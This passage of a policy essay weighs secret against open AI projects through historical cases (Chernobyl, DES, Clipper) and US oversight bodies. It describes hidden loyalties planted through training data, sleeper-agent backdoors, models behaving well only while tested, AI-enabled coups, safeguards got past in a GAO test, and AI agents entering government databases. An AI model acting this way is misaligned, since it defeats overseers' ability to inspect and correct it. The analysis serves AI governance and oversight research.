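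Soviet submarine reactors were just as secret and much more dangerous. In 1961 a coolant leak aboard the K-19 exposed its crew to so much radiation that eight men died within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during the refuelling of the K-431 killed ten. The two navies used similar machines, and the Soviet navy was at least as secretive, so something other than secrecy must explain most of the difference in their safety records.

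### Chernobyl

The Soviet RBMK reactor at Chernobyl was civilian, but it came from a closed system. The ministry responsible for its design also built Soviet nuclear weapons, and until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of that ministry. Rules required the designers to list every way a plant departed from the safety regulations. They listed none for Chernobyl's fourth reactor, so nobody planned measures to compensate for the many departures that a later Soviet commission found.

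Two features made the reactor dangerous. Water in the core absorbs some neutrons, so when the water boiled into steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up and boil more of it. The control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, took 18 seconds to insert fully and had a defect. Each had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod went back in, the graphite pushed this water aside, and the reaction in the bottom of the core briefly sped up.

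Engineers had several warnings. In 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, damaged the reactor. In 1983 engineers saw the effect of the rods while starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and again while starting up Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised restrictions on fully withdrawing the rods. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, nobody imposed the restrictions and the matter was apparently forgotten.

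On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running. They had pulled out almost all the control rods. When they ordered a shutdown, the rods going back in probably set off the final power surge that destroyed the reactor, though the IAEA review could not establish this for certain.

The operators at Chernobyl had to keep a minimum number of control rods, or their equivalent, in the core. They thought this rule was meant to keep power evenly spread, and did not know that breaking it could make the reactor unstable. The computer that calculated how many rods' equivalent was in the core was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the limits were added to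 the rulebook after the Leningrad accident, and that staff at his plant and others thought they concerned power distribution. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the disaster and had an interest in blaming the design, but the IAEA's advisers reached the same conclusion about what the operators believed.

Secrecy was only one of the causes of the Chernobyl accident. The plant's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, and better communication could have fixed that. But the warning about the rods did reach the plants, and nobody acted on it. The IAEA review also blames pressure for production, poor safety analysis and the operators' decision to change the test while running it. Soviet authorities had also failed to act on the public lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The IAEA's advisers thought independent review would "surely" have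 revealed the design flaws. It probably would have, since Soviet engineers had already measured both flaws, but a reviewer without the power to close a reactor might have achieved no more than the chief designer's letter did.

Outsiders did help find the cause afterwards, once they had some of the data. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules, and did not mention the defect in the rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and many foreign specialists repeated it. But the Soviet delegation had also handed over data on the state of the reactor. When foreign analysts put these data into their own models, some could not reproduce the power surge that the Soviet scientists had described. They looked for another cause and proposed that the rods had made the reaction worse.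 Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the effect in 1987.

### A cipher with hidden strengths

In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed a cipher for commercial use, with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The government adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in it.

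Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explained the silence 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He disclosed that by 1974 the IBM team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis and had built the cipher to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided to keep the design reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and reduced America's advantage in codebreaking. Coppersmith attributes the knowledge to IBM's own team, although some accounts credit the NSA with secretly strengthening DES.

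The attack works by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes each message with a secret key and passes it through a set of lookup tables, repeating this for 16 rounds. The key cancels out of the difference between the two messages at the input to each table. If a table turns a given input difference into a particular output difference more often than chance, the attacker can predict how differences will travel through the cipher and eventually deduce the key.

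IBM chose the tables so that no prediction about one table would be right more than a quarter of the time. If an attacker needs to predict *n* tables, and treats them as independent, the chance of getting them all right is at most

(1/4)^*n*

The designers aimed for an average of at least 1.6 affected tables per round. An attacker has to predict 12 rounds, with about 19 affected tables in total, so the prediction has at most a 1 in 275 billion chance of being right. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. They found that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion chosen messages. Their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, notes Coppersmith's disclosure, which came shortly before the book went to the printer.

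In this case a small team with secret knowledge was about 16 years ahead of the public and used its lead to make a safer product. But the secrecy left users of other ciphers less secure. In the late 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT promoted a cipher called FEAL, which outsiders broke with methods of this kind. NTT's designers could have avoided the weakness if IBM had published what it knew.

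Outsiders were also right about the DES key. It is only 56 bits long, and academic critics complained from the start that a wealthy attacker could try every key. *Data Encryption Standard*, an encyclopedia article, describes the version the government chose as stronger against differential cryptanalysis but weaker against this kind of search. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Outsiders also discovered a better mathematical attack, called linear cryptanalysis. IBM had made sure that no single output bit of a table was close to a simple sum of its inputs, but the new attack exploited sums of several output bits.

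### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority listen in. The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified. Before each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum. Officials could use the block to recover the key. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if the checksum was right.

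Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested whether a user could get around this. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He did not know how the cipher or the checksum worked. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random blocks to the chip until it accepted one, after about that many tries. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, and the block would be useless to the government.

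*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described the flaw. The government's standards agency replied that the system had met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps (NIST, 1994). The flaw did not let anyone eavesdrop on users, but it let people willing to modify their equipment defeat the wiretap access that was the government's only reason for designing a new chip instead of using an existing one.

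The secret cipher, Skipjack, held up better than the system around it. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, outside cryptographers soon published an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but none on the full cipher. The NSA had decades of experience attacking ciphers but little experience building wiretap access into commercial telephones. According to Blaze, it had also planned the system in a hurry after learning that AT&T was about to sell an encrypted telephone without such access.

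### Why some secret programmes did better

The table compares the six programmes on four conditions that might explain their results.

| Programme | Did frequent use reveal mistakes? | Could someone independent stop the work? | Did the people operating it know its dangers? | Was a first failure survivable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | No | Unclear | Yes, the leading scientists did | No |
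| Castle Bravo | Rarely; large tests were few | No; the military rejected safety advice | Partly | Yes, but with deaths and lasting contamination |
| US naval reactors | Yes | Partly; Rickover could stop the fleet but supervised his own designs | Yes | Usually |
| RBMK reactors | Yes, but the lessons led to few changes | No | No | Yes at Leningrad; disastrous at Chernobyl |
| DES | Yes, for codebreaking in general | Unclear | No, but users could not trigger the weakness | Yes |
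| Clipper | No; the wiretap feature was new | Unclear | No | Yes |

Practical experience accounts for much of the difference between DES and the wiretap feature of the Clipper chip, but experience alone is not enough. RBMK reactors ran for years and gave clear warnings, yet no person or body in the Soviet system could make the ministry repair or close them. Rickover had that power over the US fleet, and his crews' reports went to someone who could act on them.

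Telling operators about a danger matters most when their own choices can trigger it. A bank could use DES safely without knowing why IBM had chosen the cipher's tables, whereas Chernobyl's operators created the dangerous state because they misunderstood a rule. The staff of an AI project are more like the reactor operators, because they decide what access to give an agent and whether to stop a test. OpenAI's staff made such decisions in July 2026 without understanding what the agents' message board meant. A project that compartmentalises knowledge could easily put its staff in the same position.

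An AI project would get plenty of practice at handling common faults, because a model can handle millions of tasks a day. It couldn't prepare for a complete loss of control in the same way, because it might not recover from the first one. The closest precedent for such a danger is the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, in which physicists set a worst-case limit before anyone ran the test. Nobody can yet do this for alignment, because researchers have no equation that compares the forces pushing a model towards dangerous behaviour with those holding it back. They therefore can't deliberately overestimate the danger and show that a safety margin remains.

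### What the comparison can't settle

Secret programmes can hide failures more easily, so their record looks better than it was. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym. The public learned of it mainly from an exiled scientist in 1976, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. In 1949 an American plant at Hanford, Washington, deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment that the public did not hear about until 1986. A study of nuclear safety written in 1970 would have missed both events because they were still secret. Secrecy can also hide successes. An agency that quietly repairs a flaw gets no credit for it, and the encryption standard DES looked suspicious for almost two decades because its designers would not explain its strengths.

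The atmospheric calculation is also a biased example, because if the physicists had been wrong and the air had caught fire, nobody would have survived to record the failure. We can therefore infer little from its good result about how often secret teams get such questions right, although the physicists' method still deserves credit.

Gibbons warns against relying too much on nuclear comparisons and quotes two experts who note that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. Much of the harm from AI could come from its users, a kind of risk that neither Rickover's inspectors nor the Soviet ministry had to worry about.

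An AI system could also be harder to inspect than the technology in these programmes, because it might recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts. People hid the faults in the earlier programmes, but the machines behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing them. Engineers found the effect of the graphite on RBMK control rods as soon as they ran the right test. A weakness in a cipher gives no outward sign, but it is still there when an expert looks for it. A secret AI project that copied the Navy's examinations would have to find a way to examine its model without the model detecting it.

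## Who can hold a secret project to account?

Soviet engineers had measured the faults in the Chernobyl reactor years before the accident, but nobody outside the ministry could force it to fix them. Holding a secret AI project to account also requires both knowledge and power. Someone must be able to stop the work, punish people who conceal problems, and prevent the leaders from using the AI for their own purposes.

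Preventing that kind of abuse is different from finding errors. A reviewer looking for flaws and an honest director both want the model to do what its developers intend. If the director intends to use it against political opponents, a model that helps is working as intended and may well pass a safety test.

Executive Order 13526, which governs American classification, forbids officials from classifying information to hide a crime, a mistake or an embarrassment. But the officials who might want to hide something also decide what to classify. Officials who classify too much almost never face a penalty, while leakers can go to prison.

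### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. It examines how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could stage a coup with only a handful of accomplices, by using AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials a coup usually needs.

If a plot needs *k* people and each independently goes along with probability *q*, the chance that nobody refuses is *q*^*k*. At *q* = 90%, this is 0.5% for a plot that needs 50 people and 73% for one that needs three. Real plotters don't decide independently, though. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. Large plots therefore succeed more often than the formula implies, but they still include more people who might give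 them away.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways someone could use AI to stage a coup. A president might insist that the army's AI systems obey him even when his orders are illegal. The heads of a project might keep its best system to themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons, while courts and legislators had nothing comparable. Or someone might build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

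A person who controls training could create a hidden loyalty by adding examples in which the model helps its secret master under certain conditions and behaves normally otherwise. The model would pass tests that didn't reproduce those conditions, and ministries and armed forces might then adopt it. Once AI systems did most of the research, a disloyal model could also pass the loyalty on to the models it helped to train, and very few people would need to know.

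Experiments suggest that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from the larger models. Anthropic researchers later detected such models with simple measurements of their internal activity, but nobody knows whether those measurements would detect a loyalty that developers had tried to hide from them. Responding to a year in the prompt is also much simpler than judging when a coup would succeed.

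Access makes a large difference to whether auditors find a model's hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. Leaders who had built a hidden loyalty into a model would have strong reason to deny inspectors that access.

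Secrecy helps plotters in other ways too. In a compartmented project, an engineer who notices strange training data may have no right to ask what it is for. Legislators can't demand a share of a capability if they don't know it exists. A leader who wants to hide an important training run can cite the risk of spies.

Security measures such as vetting, detailed logs and a rule that two people must approve each change to training could stop a foreign agent or a lone employee from planting a hidden loyalty in the AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend strong information security partly for this reason. These measures protect much less well against the project's leaders, who may be able to grant exceptions and decide who reads the logs.

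### What Congress, courts and the public can no longer do

The Manhattan Project showed how little most legislators may know about a programme they fund. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state, which was built to make plutonium for the bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him not to investigate it, and Truman agreed. He learned what the project was for only when he became president in April 1945.

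Publicity can enable Congress to stop a programme. In late 2002 newspapers drew attention to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. Congress cut off funding the next year. But several parts of the research continued under the classified intelligence budget, where opponents could no longer follow it.

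Congress can also examine commercial AI systems without their makers' cooperation. In spring 2026 its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT at a senator's request. Investigators got past the safeguards of each in under 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The office published its conclusions but withheld its methods. The GAO could not have run this test on a model that only cleared staff may use, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

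Courts depend on evidence that a secret project can withhold. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians aboard sued and requested the accident report. The Air Force replied that releasing it would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, a daughter of one of the dead men found that it described poor maintenance but revealed little about the secret equipment. A later court still refused to reopen the case, because the report contained some information about how the aircraft worked. If a secret AI system injured someone, the family could face the same obstacle.

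Secrecy can keep people from challenging a government program in court, because they may be unable to prove that it affects them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to be listening to them. Only the government knew whose calls it was intercepting. By contrast, four non-profit groups could cite specific incidents when they sued five AI developers in November 2026 to stop them from building more capable systems. Nagle reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that the groups pointed to agents entering a government health database and state vote-count data.

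Journalists can sometimes expose classified programs, but slowly. The NSA began intercepting Americans' international calls without warrants in 2001. The *New York Times* learned of the program, held the story for about a year at the White House's request, and published it in December 2005.

Journalists' sources take a serious risk. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained through official channels about waste and threats to privacy in one of the agency's programmes, and later spoke to a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. Their case collapsed the following year, and he pleaded guilty to a minor offence, but by then he had lost his career.

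Voters can punish only what they hear about. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those voters had seen the data centres, used the products and read about the accidents. They would have much less information for judging a secret project.

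### What survives behind closed doors

Congress created its two permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigations into abuses by the CIA and other agencies. Their members can question officials in private, read classified documents and recommend cutting a programme's budget. By law, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. An AI project inside the Pentagon might answer mainly to the armed services committees. For the Pentagon's most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can waive the normal written reports and brief only a few senior members.

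Such briefings can inform legislators without giving them the means to act. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the warrantless wiretapping programme. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as a record of his doubts. A senator judging a safety case for an advanced AI system would need technical help even more.

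Even a legislator who understands a programme may not be able to correct a false public statement about it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and added that it did not do so wittingly. Wyden knew that the agency was collecting their telephone records, but he could not say so publicly because the information was classified. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked agency documents.

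Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments who can read secret files, interview staff and report crimes to prosecutors. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, found that interrogators had used unauthorised methods on prisoners, but most of his report stayed secret until 2009. In 2014 a successor found that CIA employees had improperly accessed computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the same interrogations. That finding was a real check on the agency's interference with its overseers.

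An inspector general can't order a project to stop, and some department heads can block an investigation on national security grounds if they tell Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees it existed, and they obtained it. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 more inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

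These bodies would still make a secret AI project safer than one that no outsider could see. They work best against subordinates who hide things from their leaders, and worst when the president or the project's director is responsible for the wrongdoing. Davidson and colleagues worry most about plots by these leaders.

### Is a private company more answerable?

The alternative to a secret government project could be an open government project or a private one. Companies run by unelected executives own today's leading AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a company's chief executive should not have sole command of superintelligence, because they might use it to overthrow the government. He preferred a government project because the constitution, the courts and the military chain of command have restrained leaders for more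 than two centuries.

Private checks can be weak even when they carry formal authority. OpenAI's non-profit board used its authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The six companies that signed the voluntary accord of September 2026 aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, CNA reports.

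The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it doesn't apply to private firms. Companies can also fight disclosure laws in court. California requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, argues that this violates its right to free speech. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the case has gone to an appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges adopt the strictest standard and rule against California, nearly any law requiring disclosure could be at risk.

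Companies' accidents can stay hidden for months even when they aren't classified. In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and the public learned of it in September. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May, but this was not confirmed until September. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack much faster because the victim announced it.

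A delay of three or four months is long for a technology in which rivals can catch up in about half a year, and customers can't protect themselves during the delay. But a classified accident could stay secret much longer. Under Executive Order 13526, records can remain classified for 25 years before automatic declassification, and officials can exempt some for longer.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how much of the government can see the project. Congress and the courts have stronger powers over an agency than over a company, but they use those powers when they know there is something to investigate. A company's leaders have to worry about prosecutors, regulators, competitors and customers. The leaders of a secret state project may face fewer of these pressures and, unlike a company's leaders, some may already command police or soldiers. A president who wanted to abuse the AI system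 might find a company harder to control, particularly if its staff could resign and speak publicly.

### The secret rules for testing company models

The closest current American case is a secret review of private companies' AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary system for examining the most capable models, mainly because of their hacking capabilities, but it did not create a government AI project.

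Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", who may get it before the public does. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence or permission for new models.

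On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and the thresholds for review were classified. The framework itself was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

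Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework's text on 7 August. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government was using. On 1 September it sued four agencies and White House offices. By mid-September it had received 132 almost entirely redacted pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein.

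The lawsuit has since produced little. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If officials had classified the framework, the group's position would be even weaker, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records and judges rarely overrule classification decisions.

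Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secret rules are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She also expects them to lead to mistakes that openness would have prevented. The rules may also favour large companies. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small firm can't plan for a review if it doesn't know what would trigger one.

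A Semafor journalist partly defended the secrecy in a column, arguing that there was little to hide yet because nobody can certify an AI model as safe. He thought the main purpose of the process was to give the government early notice of new capabilities. Those could help it attack and defend computer networks, an advantage it would want to keep private. He conceded that a secret process does not inspire confidence. Keeping the tests secret also prevents a company from training its model to pass the specific questions.

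These reasons support hiding the tests and the weaknesses they find, but they don't explain why officials withhold an unclassified description of the procedure. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some review before release is reasonable and proposes treating it like export controls. For decades the US government has published the limits on encryption and computer hardware above which companies face restrictions, while classifying how it assesses the products. Her proposals would divide the framework as follows.

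| Part of the review | Known position | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for review | Classified | Publish the types of capability and the standard of evidence |
| Technical tests | Classified | Keep classified |
| Length | Up to 30 days; rules for extensions unclear | Set a maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power |
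| Early access for other organisations | About 100 have it; no published criteria | Publish the criteria |
| Disputed decisions | No published appeal process | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| Results | No duty to publish | Annual figures, prompt notice of any restriction and reports to Congress |

If a threshold is published, developers can aim to stay just below it. De Mooy gives the example of limits based on the computing used in training, which companies can avoid by improving a model after training with relatively little computing. She would therefore use a published limit only to select models for closer examination, and let officials revise it.

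Her demand for written reasons responds to an export control order that shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days that summer. Customers lost a service they relied on, with no published standard for when it would return. She wants the reviewers to notify Congress or an inspector general if they fail to report, and the programme to expire if they keep failing. This would give a body outside the review some power over it even though the tests stayed secret.

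The Commerce Department's public testing centre has become less able to help hold secret projects to account. The Associated Press reports that it has no permanent director and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that its informal reporting to the White House will let politics influence its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments.

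A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make NSA review compulsory before a model's release. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release a model if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would let the NSA delay releases, which it can't do under the order, so it would be more important to know who supervises the agency's decisions.

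The new Congress could demand the framework when it meets in January 2027. Several Democrats have promised investigations of AI companies and of the White House's ties to them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. But Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

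## How does the answer change with the difficulty of alignment?

Classification can make theft harder, but it leaves fewer people to find faults in the system. Whether it makes a project safer overall depends largely on how hard alignment is. A project loses little by keeping reviewers out if its system is almost certainly sound, but if the system probably has a dangerous flaw, missing that flaw may be a bigger risk than theft.

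### Easy, hard or out of reach

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, alignment requires little more than existing methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers or on a written set of principles. The main remaining dangers are misuse and shifts in power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

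Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that aligning AI might be as hard as building a steam engine, landing on the moon, or settling P versus NP, a mathematical question that researchers have failed to answer for half a century. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands his account into a finer scale.

Three cases are enough to compare secrecy with openness:

- **Easy:** standard methods work, and dangerous flaws are rare.
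- **Hard but solvable:** flaws are likely, but reviewers can find them with effort.
- **Beyond present reach:** a sufficiently powerful system is almost certain to have a dangerous flaw, and almost nobody can detect it.

The last case is slightly broader than Anthropic's pessimistic scenario because it includes a problem that researchers might solve in a few decades but not before someone builds the system.

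### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a project can end in catastrophe in two ways: its own system has a flaw that nobody catches, or someone steals the weights and causes a disaster with them. Four numbers then determine the risk:

- *f* is the chance that the system has a dangerous flaw;
- *u* is the chance that a flaw goes uncaught;
- *t* is the chance of theft;
- *h* is the chance that a theft ends in catastrophe.

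If the two dangers are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *fu*)(1 − *th*)

Nobody has measured these quantities for a frontier project, so the values here are only illustrative. In this example, secrecy cuts the chance of theft from 0.4 to 0.15 and raises the chance of missing a flaw from 0.2 to 0.5, and *h* is 0.2. The last column of the table shows the results for a secret project where the chance of theft stays at 0.4.

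| Chance of a dangerous flaw (*f*) | Risk if open | Risk if secret | Risk if secret, with theft as likely as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| 17% | 11.1% | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| 30% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 21.8% |
| 60% | 19.0% | 32.1% | 35.6% |

In the easy case, with *f* at 5%, secrecy lowers the risk by more than a third. In the hard case, with *f* at 60%, it raises the risk from 19% to 32%. Secrecy starts to raise the risk when *f* is near 17%, because it reduces the danger from theft, *th*, by 0.05 but increases *u* by 0.3. By this rough calculation, secrecy does more harm than good once *f* is above about 0.05/0.3, or one in six.

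Secrecy didn't keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project. If it doesn't keep thieves out of a state AI project either, it only adds risk, whatever the value of *f*.

The break-even point shifts a lot when the other assumptions change. The next table keeps the same chances of theft and the same *u* of 0.2 for an open project.

| Chance that a theft ends in catastrophe (*h*) | Secret project misses 30% of flaws | Misses 50% | Misses 80% |
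|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Secrecy is safer if *f* is below 12% | Below 4% | Below 2% |
| 20% | Below 47% | Below 17% | Below 8% |
| 50% | At any *f* | Below 41% | Below 22% |

The value of *h* depends on who steals the weights and what they already have. A terrorist group might gain an ability it could not get elsewhere. A state whose own models are six months behind gains less, unless a six-month lead is enough to decide which state dominates. As open-weight models improve, *h* falls, because a thief gains little from stealing what anyone can soon download.

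A project that recruited excellent cleared reviewers and gave them full access would be in the first column, where secrecy is safer over a much wider range. If the reviewers all tended to miss the same kind of problem, the project could easily be in the last column.

The number of models matters too, because a state AI project would train a series of them and each could have its own flaw. If every model has an independent 5% chance of a dangerous flaw and there is one chance of theft over the whole project, secrecy is safer if the project trains up to three models but more dangerous if it trains four or more. After ten models, the total risk is 17% with openness and 25% with secrecy. If each new model also brought a new chance of theft, the break-even point would stay near a 17% chance of a dangerous flaw per model. Models from the same project probably share many of their flaws, so the true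 effect of a long series is smaller than in this calculation.

### Easy alignment also helps a dictator

The model leaves out the risk that someone seizes power. This risk could matter most when alignment is easy, because a reliably obedient system would also obey a leader planning a coup. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is optimistic about alignment, but he notes in *Alignment is not solved* that it would be fairly easy to make a malicious version of Claude that is just as capable as the original.

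With *f* at 5%, secrecy lowers the risk by about 3.5 percentage points. But if the project's leaders had no chance of seizing power without secrecy and a 4% chance with it, that benefit would disappear. So even a government that was confident about alignment would need strong checks on its own leaders before it could count on secrecy to make the project safer.

### When nobody can align the system

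In the third case, the system is certain to have a dangerous flaw, which an open project would miss 95% of the time and a secret one 98% of the time. With the same figures for theft, the total risk is 95% under openness and 98% under secrecy. Neither policy is acceptable, so it matters more which one makes everyone more likely to stop before building such a system.

Disclosing evidence of the danger might persuade governments to stop, but disclosing details of the training methods might let more of them build the system. Suppose two projects are capable of building it, and each has an independent 80% chance of heeding a warning. Both stop 64% of the time. If the methods spread and ten projects can build it, all ten stop only 11% of the time. To restore the original odds, each would need about a 96% chance of heeding the warning. A treaty with inspections could improve these odds, because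 each government would be more willing to stop if it could see the others stopping.

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because its ideas might help people build more capable systems. In 2023 it began to shift towards policy work and public communication. The two policies are consistent, because MIRI can warn the public about dangerous AI without publishing research that would help people build it.

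Barnett and Scher set out the current plan of MIRI's governance team in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They believe that if developers build superintelligence soon, AI systems will by default take control from humanity and probably cause its extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. They hope this will lead to an international halt, which might last for decades while researchers learn how to build such systems safely.

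They compare this plan with three alternatives: a US national project, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the national project low on misuse, because it would limit the spread of dangerous models, but high on loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate light regulation high on both misuse and loss of control. If they are right, centralising and protecting AI development would reduce the risk of misuse but leave a high risk of losing control of AI.

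The case for restricting research as well as chips is that training methods improve quickly. A halt would probably rely on limiting access to specialised chips, since frontier training needs many thousands of them. But if methods become three times as efficient each year, then after five years a developer can train the same system with 1/243 of the computing power, which is much easier to hide. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI therefore want governments to ban the publication of research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. This form of secrecy is meant to protect a halt rather than a national lead.

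Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. They argue that even governments that doubt the danger of misalignment would find it useful to be able to halt, because this would also help against terrorism and international instability.

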